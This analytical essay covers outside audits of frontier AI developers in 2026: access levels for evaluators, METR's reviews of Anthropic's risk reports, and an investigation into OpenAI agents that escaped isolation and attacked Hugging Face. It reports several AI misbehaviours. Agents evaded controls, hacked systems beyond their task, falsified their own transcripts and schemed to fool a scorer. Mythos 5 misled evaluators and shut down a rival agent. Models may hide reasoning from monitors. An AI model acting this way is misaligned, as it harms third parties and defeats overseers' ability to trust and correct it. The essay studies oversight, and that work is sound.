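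Charnock and colleagues proposed three access levels in January 2026, ten months before Goyal and colleagues published their experiments. Each level includes the access granted at the one below. They designed the levels for tests of dangerous abilities and to interpret the "appropriate" access that the EU's code of practice requires. They drew on earlier research, company practice and discussions with experts, so the levels are informed judgments rather than experimental results.

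| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries, including to versions without safety training; the model's full reasoning; control over the filters | System prompt, outline of the training data, performance of the safeguards, brief statements about internal tests | At least 20 working days | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| AL2 | Fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data, word probabilities, responses of the filters | Detailed methods of internal tests, settings of the model's tools | At least 20 working days | Models with much greater abilities |
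| AL3 | Activations, gradients, full access to the filters | Detailed breakdown of the training data, full internal test reports, rules for staff access | More than 20 working days | Step changes in ability, or releases that depend on the results |

Even the lowest level is fairly demanding, because an ordinary customer cannot switch off the filters or query a version of the model without safety training. The evaluators who had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 would have missed AL1 on the time requirement alone. Charnock and colleagues nevertheless thought that developers could already offer AL2 without serious security risks. They considered AL3 experimental because they knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box methods on a closed model.

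Word probabilities, part of AL2, can save an evaluator a lot of work. Suppose a model gives a harmful one-word answer 1 percent of the time. An evaluator who can only read answers might have to ask the question hundreds of times to estimate that rate, whereas one who can read the probabilities may need to ask only once. A thief can also use the probabilities to help work out the model's size and design, so the developer has some reason to withhold them.

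Charnock and colleagues wrote that the different aspects of access do not appear to substitute for one another. For example, an evaluator with only black-box access would struggle to find a backdoor even if she had the entire training dataset. Goyal and colleagues concluded that resources can sometimes replace each other, but the two positions overlap. In the swapped-answer task, no number of queries made up for seeing only the yes-or-no answer, which fits Charnock and colleagues' view. Charnock and colleagues also accept that word probabilities could partly compensate for a short evaluation. Whether one resource can replace another seems to depend on the fault the auditor is looking for.

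The lie-detection results also suggest room for an access level between AL2 and AL3. The largest improvement came from the first hidden layer, but AL2 goes no further than word probabilities, while AL3 includes all the activations and gradients. The probes didn't need a full record of even one layer. The researchers averaged the activations over the whole reply and compressed them from several thousand numbers to 256. A developer could supply such a summary through a controlled interface, although someone would first have to check whether it revealed anything valuable about the model.

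A higher level of access might be the wrong request for other audits. An auditor measuring a fairness gap, for example, would gain more from another 10,000 queries than from the model's activations. Goyal and colleagues therefore recommend that rules specify access, data and computing power together for each type of audit. They left out documents, logs, training data and time, which Casper and colleagues or Charnock and colleagues consider important, but suggest that others could study these in the same way.

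### Who should hold the access

Goyal and colleagues relate their work to a choice between a few embedded evaluators with deep access and many outside auditors with less access but more independence. Their results suggest that outside auditors could measure fairness gaps well if the developer allowed enough queries and reported the answers honestly. An auditor looking for lies or swapped answers would benefit more from working inside the company, or at least from an interface that exposed some of the internals.

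But these experiments don't show who should have access. The researchers had every level of access themselves, knew the right answers and faced no developer that delayed, objected or asked for redactions. Most of their models were tiny, and the four large ones had public weights. The "auditor" was a small neural network, so the experiments couldn't test whether having an employer or a contract to renew affects an audit. It would give an employee and an outsider the same score if they had the same queries and activations, but the two might still differ in which faults they looked for and whether they could publish their findings.

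## METR's reviews of the developers' risk reports

METR's reviews offer some evidence of how a developer behaves in practice when an outsider asks for access. Anthropic writes risk reports in which it sets out how much danger it believes its models pose and why. Since 2025, METR has read confidential versions of these reports and published its opinion of the arguments.

METR began by testing early versions of GPT-4 and Claude in 2023, when it was part of the Alignment Research Center, a research nonprofit. It has since described those tests as informal pilots or research collaborations and said that people should not regard them as audits. Its nondisclosure agreements neither allowed nor required it to tell anyone outside the companies what it found, and nobody formally expected the results to influence a release. OpenAI also did not let METR fine-tune GPT-4 or test the final version, though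 it acknowledged that a reliable judgment would require both. The final version could handle longer texts than the earlier ones and might therefore have overcome some of their limits.

### The 2025 pilot

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage. Sabotage here means a model acting on its own, against its developer's wishes, in a way that contributes to a later catastrophe, for example by poisoning the training data of future models or copying itself to outside servers. The argument rested on three claims: Opus 4 was unreliable at complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning during them, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

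Anthropic gave a small METR team the unredacted report, a draft of the company's internal review, sample data from its behavioral tests and the evidence it had used to rule out dangerous autonomy. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the team also sent Anthropic an "assurance checklist", a list of assumptions for the company to confirm or explain. One assumption was that METR could get about the same performance from the model as Anthropic's staff could. Another was that training had not penalized the model for reasoning about deception in its private notes.

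The second assumption matters because developers monitor those notes for signs of misbehavior. If training penalizes a model for writing down a plan to cheat, the model may learn to cheat without writing the plan down, and the monitor will then miss it. Anthropic first answered that the training pressure on the notes had been negligible. It already had the relevant records, but it investigated further only when METR asked for details. It then found that the pressure might not have been negligible and revised parts of its report. METR later said that its questions had helped Anthropic notice miscommunication among its staff.

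METR wanted to check the other answers by interviewing employees who had not seen them. Anthropic asked for volunteers and let METR contact them and other staff privately, but METR had completed only one interview when it published. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies.

METR agreed that the risk was low. Its main objection was that training could have taught Opus 4 to conceal a bad motive automatically, without written reasoning. The model might also recognize a test without writing that down, in which case its good behavior in Anthropic's tests would be weaker evidence than the company claimed. METR also objected that Anthropic had not explained how it judged the difficulty of some kinds of sabotage. Poisoning training data, for instance, might be fairly easy if the company took no precautions against it.

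Anthropic had also cited auditing games, including the one by Marks and colleagues, as evidence that its audits could catch a misaligned model. METR found the auditors' success unsurprising, especially when they had the training data, because the planted flaws were so broad and easy to trigger. The games were therefore little evidence that the same methods would catch a subtle or rare flaw.

An earlier draft of METR's review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues, and the published version lists 3 significant and 9 minor ones. Between the two versions, Anthropic fixed many of the problems and METR added some new issues to the list.

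METR also assessed what Anthropic had removed from the public version. The redactions were small and covered details such as how the company trains its models and filters their data. METR agreed that these details could help competitors and considered the redactions reasonable. Only two mattered to its conclusions. One concerned the differences between Opus 4 and 4.1, and the other was an estimate of how much more effective compute Anthropic had used for Opus 4 than for an earlier model. (Effective compute is computing power adjusted for improvements in training methods.) At METR's suggestion, the public report mentioned that METR had seen the estimate, but METR could not directly verify it.

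### The February 2026 report

METR next reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic showed METR five passages that were missing from the public version and answered more than two dozen questions. METR (2026) published two versions of its review in March, one for the report Anthropic released on February 11 and one for a revision METR received on March 3. In the second version, *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR describes the evidence as generally clear but asks for more analysis in places.

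A May review of the part of Anthropic's February risk report about automated research and development was much more critical. Anthropic claimed that Opus 4.6 and any weaker Claude model posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. It argued that Opus 4.6 could not easily do the job of an entry-level Anthropic researcher, and that AI research would serve as an early indicator for other fields. Most of the company's autonomy tests had become too easy for the model, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

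METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* finds several faults in the survey. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 percent. An employee who put the chance at 45 percent would have chosen the same answer as one who put it at 1 percent, so sixteen such answers can't establish that a risk is very low.

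The wording may also have encouraged reassuring answers. Employees read in the survey's opening line that Anthropic would use it to help decide whether the model had reached a particular danger threshold. The key question appeared in a table about abilities that the company did not expect to see in the next three months. Five employees initially gave a higher answer than "unlikely". Anthropic contacted those five to clarify their answers and then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold, but one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on them, but it saw only summaries of the conversations. Its earlier randomized trials had also made it doubt that people can accurately judge how much AI affects their work.

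METR's other main criticism would have applied even to a perfect survey. Anthropic had tried to rule out full automation, but METR was uncertain whether that was enough to consider the risk low, because AI could greatly speed up research well before fully automating it. For example, models might write all the code, run the experiments and analyze the results while people only chose the direction. METR also wanted an explicit argument that AI research would be automated before other dangerous fields, such as work on biological weapons.

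METR agreed with the report's conclusion but found that the report did not adequately support it. With only Anthropic's original evidence, METR would probably have disagreed. Its confidence came from its own tests of Opus 4.6 and from months of customer use without any credible report that the model had automated a dangerous field. Anthropic could not have had the evidence from customer use when it released the model in February. The low risk that METR found in May therefore doesn't show that Anthropic had good enough grounds for its claim at the time.

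METR again wrote two versions of its review. The updated one leaves out two objections because METR expected Anthropic to correct its account of the missing answer and to specify that the improvements to the model's tools would be "modest". The corrections would make the report more accurate but would not fix the survey's flaws. For future surveys, METR recommended more participants, neutral wording and an answer option such as "less than 1 percent". It also suggested that Anthropic track more direct measures of progress, such as the efficiency of its training methods.

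### The Frontier Risk Report

In these reviews, METR responded to a case that Anthropic had built. METR made its own assessment in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which appeared in May and covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The previous autumn, METR's *Progress Report* (2025) had announced the aim of comprehensively assessing the near-term risk, across the industry, that people would lose control of frontier systems.

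Each company let METR test its most capable internal model and read the model's unedited reasoning. Each also supplied confidential information about how its staff used AI, how it monitored that use and how fast its models were improving. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies then decided what confidential information METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report. METR examined whole companies rather than single products, so it could cover models that customers could not access.

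METR asked whether AI agents inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that run without human knowledge or permission. It divided the evidence into means, motive and opportunity. It concluded that the agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments but could not make them very hard to detect or shut down. It expected this to change substantially within months and tentatively planned another assessment for late 2026.

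The companies had no right to approve the public text. They received a draft a week before publication, and METR made only minor edits in response. METR had more independence than under its earlier agreements, but the companies kept considerable influence. A company could withdraw quietly before approving the use of its information, so readers cannot know whether a fifth company took part and left. METR mentioned redactions only when it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions. It also left out some unflattering claims it thought were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant, and it avoided inviting comparisons between the companies.

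METR said it made some of these choices because it needed good relations with the developers. One reader commented that METR needed the relationship more than the companies needed the evaluation. That seems right for a voluntary scheme, and it makes the report's industry-wide conclusion more useful than any impression it gives of a particular company. The report also doesn't compare developers, which limits its value to customers or regulators who want to know which one is more careful.

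METR's staff have also tested the companies' safeguards directly. In 2026, according to METR's *Updates*, they helped test the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their own AI agents, and found new weaknesses at both companies.

### The August 2026 report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers models the company had on July 15, including Claude Mythos 5 and a model used only internally. ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ*, a Japanese news story, reported that Anthropic had raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". In controlled tests, Mythos 5 had sometimes misled evaluators about the quality of its work and had shut down a competing agent.

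METR reviewed one section of Anthropic's Risk Report in October. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes the review as relatively lightweight because the reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. In his blog post *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that METR questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk was low.

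METR had far more evidence for the section on automated research. It spent 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October, examining how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's summary of what it could see, which included test scores for unreleased models, records of computing power, data on the efficiency of training methods, internal surveys and about 15 interviews with key staff. Much of this was the kind of direct evidence METR had asked for in May. Anthropic still withheld a few items it considered too sensitive, and the interviews excluded some topics.

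The dispute was about an early warning threshold Anthropic had set for itself. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes it as the point at which AI speeds up the company's research enough to fit two years of progress into one. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better versions of themselves.) By then, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring all AI development inside the company. In August it wrote that it did not believe its models had reached the threshold.

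METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report (August 2026)* (2026) agrees that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but METR found it plausible that these models had already crossed the threshold. This matters even if the risk was low, because the threshold is meant to give the company time to prepare before the danger becomes high.

METR estimated that by October, Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It attributed most of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI,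 and Rodriguez gives METR's best guess of that share as about 80 percent.

These figures don't settle whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold. If progress was 1.9 times as fast and AI caused 80 percent of the increase, a simple calculation gives

1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) = 1.72

so AI alone would have fitted about 1.7 years of progress into one. With the upper end of the interval, 2.8, the same calculation gives 2.44. They also describe the pace in October, three months after the date that Anthropic's report covered. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, nevertheless thought that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the threshold already.

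Outsiders cannot easily judge who is right, because the public has seen only part of the argument. METR submitted an assessment of about 100 pages. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic then redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." METR could disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss. It added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even a reader who trusts METR's honesty might have drawn a different conclusion from the full data.

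The secrecy has a plausible justification. A detailed account of what makes research faster would help competitors speed up their own, which could increase the danger that METR was investigating. Mowshowitz accepted the redactions as necessary for getting any report, but wanted Congress to subpoena the full version. Lawmakers could then check METR's reasoning without making it public.

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own but that it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up research, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. He said the company would publish its own analysis within weeks and that this work was separate from Anthropic's later commitment to embedded evaluators.

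### What METR has to take on trust

METR accepts no payment for these assessments, though developers give it access to their models and don't charge it for using them. It has also publicly contradicted Anthropic twice, in May and November, which is some evidence that developers have not captured it. The terms of its reviews have varied considerably.

| Review | Developer's control over publication | What the developer removed |
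|---|---|---|
| 2025 pilot | Review of METR's text, understood to be for protecting secrets | Nothing |
| Automated research, February report | Veto and redaction | Nothing |
| Frontier Risk Report | Control over confidential information, but not over the public text | Some details, not all of them noted |
| Misalignment, August report | Veto and redaction | Nothing |
| Automated research, August report | Redaction of any non-public information | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

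Anthropic never used its veto, even when METR called the company's evidence inadequate. But an unused veto can still affect a review, because an evaluator who knows about it may soften a criticism in advance. METR has said it wants future agreements to allow only redactions.

A dishonest developer would be a more serious problem. METR acknowledged after the 2025 pilot that it had taken many of Anthropic's claims on good faith and that its practices would not withstand a developer trying to game the review. The correction about training pressure, for example, came about because METR asked a question and Anthropic investigated and reported an embarrassing answer. METR did not find the problem in the training records itself. A less honest company could have repeated its first answer, and METR would probably not have known.

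More interviews would make such deception harder, especially if METR chose the employees and their employer did not learn what they said. Direct access to the training records would help more. The 11-week assessment moved in this direction, but Anthropic still supplied the data and helped analyze it.

All four companies also took part voluntarily. Developers that expect a bad result can decline, so the cooperation METR received may not be typical. Even a willing company might cooperate less if a reviewer were about to find a high risk. So far METR has mostly agreed with Anthropic that the danger was low, and nobody has seen how either would behave if METR disagreed.

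### Reviews of whether a company keeps its own rules

METR's reviews mainly assess whether a developer's argument about risk is sound. A company could make a sound argument and still break its own rules, for example by giving too many employees access to a model it had promised to restrict. *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, considers having an independent party check whether the company follows its safety framework, the document in which it commits to particular tests and precautions. Gomez and colleagues would give a similar task to an internal audit department.

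The main benefit claimed for such reviews is that companies would comply more often if they knew someone would check. Boards, employees, customers and governments would also have better grounds for trusting a company's promises. But the reviews carry the security risks and expense of any outside audit, and a bad finding could damage the company's reputation. Fear of that damage benefits the public by giving companies a reason to comply, although a mistaken finding could harm a careful company. Practices from other industries could reduce these problems but not eliminate them.

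The proposal leaves six questions open: who conducts the review, what information they may use, how they judge compliance, what they disclose, how the findings affect development and release, and when the review takes place. For each, it offers a minimalist, a more ambitious and a comprehensive approach.

METR's experience suggests that the timing and consequences of a review deserve as much attention as access. METR published its review of the February report about three months after Anthropic released Opus 4.6, too late to influence the release. In November, METR thought Anthropic might have crossed the early warning threshold by July. A compliance reviewer would then have had to check whether the promised security and monitoring were in place, and the company would have needed a rule for what to do if they were not. A reviewer can also hold a company only to its current framework. Companies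 can change their frameworks, as Anthropic did with its threshold for automated AI research between the February and August reports, so a company could pass a compliance review after weakening a promise it would otherwise have broken.

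## The outside investigation of the Hugging Face breach

METR's reviews of risk reports dealt mostly with potential harm, but OpenAI invited outsiders to study harm that occurred in July 2026. The company was testing its AI agents' hacking skills with reduced safeguards when the agents got around the controls that isolated them from the internet. Between July 11 and 13, hundreds of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face's systems. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), which draws on a talk OpenAI gave in August, the company discovered that it was responsible only when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

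In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reported what they learned from six days at OpenAI's offices. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, joined them as a METR contractor.

### Seven questions

On July 29, OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, and the work began that evening. The questions were which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the design of the test contributed.

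A day earlier, METR had published an outline of how outsiders should investigate such incidents. The first six questions resemble questions in that outline, and OpenAI asked for the seventh. That request was reasonable, although a developer benefits if some of the blame falls on a test that other people designed. The questions omit three topics from METR's outline: whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training produced the behavior. The agreement also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the security damage, and the quality of the company's own investigation and repairs.

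OpenAI set the investigation period as June 26 to July 13, and nearly all the records came from the last week. The last significant attack on Hugging Face took place on July 13, which partly explains the end date. But agents had used unauthorized message boards during training since May, and they continued to compromise OpenAI's own infrastructure after July 13.

These limits affected what the investigators could say about OpenAI's conduct. On July 4, heavy agent activity caused an outage in an internal system, and OpenAI opened a security investigation the next day. It paused some evaluations, replaced the affected system with a fresh copy, and approved a restart on July 7. The attack began four days later. Wijk and colleagues could report this sequence but had no mandate to judge whether the restart was reasonable, a question that matters to anyone deciding whether to trust OpenAI with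 the next test.

### Three visits

The original plan gave the investigators two days on site. OpenAI invited them back twice because they kept pointing out gaps in the records. The table shows what was available to them on each visit, according to Wijk and colleagues. A transcript is the full record of one agent's actions and written reasoning.

| Visit | Transcripts | Message-board entries | State of the findings |
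|---|---|---|---|
| July 29–31 | About 80 at first, then about 285 | About 150,000 at first; all 1.2 million late on the last day | No confident conclusions |
| August 5–6 | About 285 | 1.2 million | Main kinds of message identified; most of the attack still missing from the transcripts |
| August 15–16 | About 1,300 | 1.2 million | Nearly complete record; falsified records discovered |

During the second visit, the investigators measured how much they were missing by drawing 100 messages at random from the board and looking for the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators could trace only three of those to a transcript they had. OpenAI searched more carefully and traced six of the 15. It then repeated the exercise with about 300 messages and estimated that the investigators had records of roughly 30 percent of the relevant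 activity. On the third visit, the investigators took a new sample of 100 messages, traced 93 to the exact action that had produced them, and found the likely source of six more.

The extra records changed the findings considerably. The investigators did not learn until their third visit that agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts. If OpenAI had held them to the original two days, they would have published a report without this finding, based on transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. OpenAI deserves credit for supplying the rest. But the investigators had asked for broader data on August 3, and the company at first preferred to continue with the data they already had because assembling more would take substantial time.

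### The missing model and the AI analysts

About 95 percent of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had not intended for release. The investigators had deep outside-the-box access to the incident, including the agents' unedited reasoning, but they lacked even black-box access to this model, meaning they could not query it. OpenAI told them that it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident and that its own researchers could not use it either. The investigators therefore could not test an explanation by, for example, giving the model a solvable task and checking whether it still tried to cheat. They also had no direct access to OpenAI's internal data and had to request each set of records.

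Wijk and colleagues also had more material than anyone could read in six days, since many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes. They delegated most of the analysis to AI agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI supplied about $400,000 in computing credits and eventually raised the investigators' usage limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens per minute.

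The analysis agents wrote well over a thousand pages and made frequent mistakes. One overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. GPT-5.6 Sol also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was reviewing. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless description. The analysis agent's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second analysis agent then suggested that the first might have been too harsh, because other agents had approved the change.

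GPT-5.6 Sol had powered about 5 percent of the agents in the attack. Wijk and colleagues noticed no lies in its analysis but were not confident that they would have caught them. On the forum LessWrong, readers of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* asked whether the team could have used another company's model. That would have been a sensible check, at least on a sample of transcripts. Wijk and colleagues said that a similar investigation in the same time would have been impossible without AI, which seems right given the quantity of data.

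### What the investigators found

About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

The test's designers estimate that 30 to 40 percent of its target programs cannot be broken in the way the test requires. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for ways to cheat, and within hours they had found a way to generate the right answers without doing the work. But they had read the paper describing the test and believed that an automatic scorer would check their transcripts and reject any answers obtained by cheating. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never turned on such a check, so the agents could have submitted the answers and received full marks. Instead, they spent days trying to fool the check they thought was there, and that effort led to the attack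 on Hugging Face.

The agents often acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack went beyond their assignment, but this rarely stopped them. Of the 533 agents already established on the message board when the attack began, more than 90 percent soon took part. One agent declined after describing the activity as malicious, and another vetoed a plan to email a stranger from a hacked account. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that had considered alerting a human, but none had done so.

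At least 96 transcripts, about 7 percent, contained falsified records, in which an agent appeared to run one command but actually ran another. The falsifications the investigators found were small, obvious trials, but they noted that more skillful ones would have been harder to detect. An auditor normally assumes that the logs are accurate, even if the company might be dishonest. In October, METR argued that developers should protect their monitoring tools as security-critical infrastructure.

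The agents' reasoning suggested that they wanted to deceive the scorer and seldom thought about deceiving people. This conclusion is less certain than the counts of agents and messages because it depends on GPT-5.6 Sol's ability and willingness to recognize deception.

### OpenAI's own report

OpenAI published its report on the same day, August 26. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives its length as 37 pages, compared with 91 for the outside report.

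OpenAI's own account covered a longer period than the outside investigation and admitted more about the company's failings. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reported that OpenAI traced the behavior to more than two months before the breach and called the incident a failure of alignment as much as of security. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. The strongest criticism of OpenAI's conduct came from OpenAI itself, because the outside investigators could not have reached that verdict under their agreement.

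The outside report concentrates on how the agents cooperated and why. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents were more often trying to learn how the scorer worked than to find answers to the test. In July, Fortune (2026) had described them as searching Hugging Face's datasets for those answers. The investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol classify 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It labeled about 60 as mainly interested in the scorer and about 30 as mainly interested in solutions or other agents' transcripts. The two motives overlapped, and the investigators had no time to check the labels carefully. If the labels are roughly right, protecting the answers better would remove only part of the agents' reason to attack, since they might target any system that could reveal how their work would be scored.

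OpenAI also concluded that the safeguards on its public products would have flagged the incident as unsafe, which implies that customers were safer than the breach suggests. The outside investigators thought it likely that the filters on public models would have blocked many of the agents' actions, but testing this was outside their remit. They did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not confirm its claims, but OpenAI drew partly on their work. Where the two reports agree, they are therefore not two independent confirmations.

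### Redaction and the next invitation

The agreement let the investigators describe the general scope and terms of their work. OpenAI could remove any other information that was not already public, which included nearly all of their evidence, but it removed only some of it. It allowed 30 of the more than 100 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning in the private version, and the investigators paraphrased some of the others. It also removed various figures and some background on how it had trained and used the main model. Wijk and colleagues state that, except where they note it, the company removed nothing else important to their conclusions.

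OpenAI also commented on successive drafts, and the investigators changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response. Readers cannot tell whether the comments corrected errors or softened the wording. The same is true of the results that OpenAI and Anthropic exchanged before publishing in 2025.

In a footnote, Wijk and colleagues write that METR depends on good relationships with developers and does not want to discourage them from sharing information about serious incidents. They knew that their report might make developers less willing to invite outsiders in the future, and they acknowledge that this affected their decisions during drafting, editing and redaction. They nevertheless "stand by our substantive claims and conclusions". They describe OpenAI as very forthcoming with answers and data, and they think the exercise set a strong precedent.

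The footnote is good evidence that a developer can influence an auditor without paying it. METR took no fee from OpenAI, and in August it announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months, so it could financially afford to lose a developer's goodwill. But only OpenAI can give METR access to OpenAI's records, and it can refuse without giving a reason. Even if OpenAI makes no threat, the investigators can work out that a hostile report might lose them that access.

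The investigators were partly concerned for the public, since people may learn more in the long run if a milder report persuades other companies to open their records after an incident. An auditor who only wanted to protect her own access would have a worse motive, but she might make the same changes to the text. Readers who know that something influenced the wording can't correct for it unless they know which passages were affected.

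The investigators kept some independence despite this influence. They published findings that embarrassed OpenAI, listed what they had not been allowed to examine, and pressed for better data until they got it. One of them later called the incident "a major warning shot" in a personal post on the blog Planned Obsolescence. METR's president, Chris Painter, submitted written testimony about the incident to the US Senate. The pressure probably affected the tone more than the findings, but the main evidence for this is the investigators' own assurance.

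One LessWrong commenter praised the investigators' work but argued that nobody should call the report independent, since OpenAI could redact it and refuse to invite its authors again. The commenter wanted a neutral body with the access and editorial freedom of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American plane crashes, and suggested that companies should be legally required to cooperate after sufficiently severe incidents. Another reader thought the report was limited but much better than having only the company's account. Both seem right, since the investigation added a great deal to public knowledge but happened because OpenAI agreed to it.

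### The dismissals at OpenAI

On October 1, five weeks after the two reports appeared, OpenAI fired three safety researchers. Tomek Korbak had been the technical contact for the outside investigators, and Mikita Balesni had also worked on the Hugging Face investigation. Jasmine Wang had helped lead the company's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough.

OpenAI said that the three safety researchers it fired had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information." It said they had done so more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). A statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* denies that the company fires anyone for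 raising concerns.

Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him, only verbally, that it was firing him for how he had communicated with the evaluator METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added in a post quoted in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believed the real reason was his warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni said OpenAI had told him that he talked too much to outside safety organizations. He took this as an accusation of leaking secrets, which he denied. Wang said OpenAI had fired her for opening an executive's email. She said she had once needed access to the inbox for work and had been unable to get that access removed.

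Later in October, Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reported that OpenAI suspected the three researchers of leaking its models' internal designs to an outside safety researcher. In September, OpenAI's security team had asked them to unlock their personal phones and found that some had set their messages to that person to disappear. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* identified him as Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three Hugging Face investigators. It also reported that OpenAI's inquiry began after a September news article about the design of its Astra model. The three researchers deny leaking the information in that article and say they broke no rules. OpenAI alleged a "pattern of misconduct", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*, but did not publish the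 details.

The public evidence does not settle who is right. Disappearing messages are consistent with a leak, but also with ordinary caution about privacy. Both accounts may be partly true, since someone whose job is to explain a company's systems to an auditor could reveal a detail they were forbidden to share while doing so.

The three feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to stop working with METR. That had not happened by October 22, when METR published the results of a three-week test of OpenAI's monitoring of its agents. One METR employee and one Redwood employee ran the test, and OpenAI again redacted some of the findings. OpenAI had also said in its October 9 statement, reproduced by Financial Express, that it was finalizing contracts with outside safety assessors.

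The dismissals could still weaken audits by making employees more guarded. During the Hugging Face investigation, nine OpenAI researchers spoke with the outside investigators in some depth, partly to explain how the company had assembled the records. Without that help, the investigators might have misjudged how much was missing. Wang later said she worried that employees would be "too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on." Even an employee who doesn't believe the researchers' version may become more careful if she doesn't know what she is allowed to say.

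In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that conduct that had been normal a month earlier now seemed to be grounds for dismissal. They asked the company to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety organizations. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* treats this request as an early test of the company's intentions. Written rules would protect secrets as well as employees. Under Anthropic's October agreement with METR, for example, staff should share information with METR's evaluators except in certain categories, including model architecture.

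## Outside tests and evaluators that caused security failures

The truth about the dismissals at OpenAI is uncertain, but other events in 2026 gave developers a more concrete reason to limit outsiders' access. AI models broke into real companies' systems during tests that outside organizations had helped to build or run. Attackers also twice targeted METR, which holds confidential material from several developers.

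### Four developers and one testing company

Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face breach in July prompted Anthropic to search the records of its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, covers 141,006 test runs. In six of them, Claude models entered the systems of three organizations.

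All six runs used test environments from Irregular, a cybersecurity evaluation company. The models were attempting capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player must break into a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but they could in fact access the internet because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. To measure the models' full abilities, Anthropic had run them without the filters and monitoring that normally prevent misuse of Claude, though the models still had their safety training.

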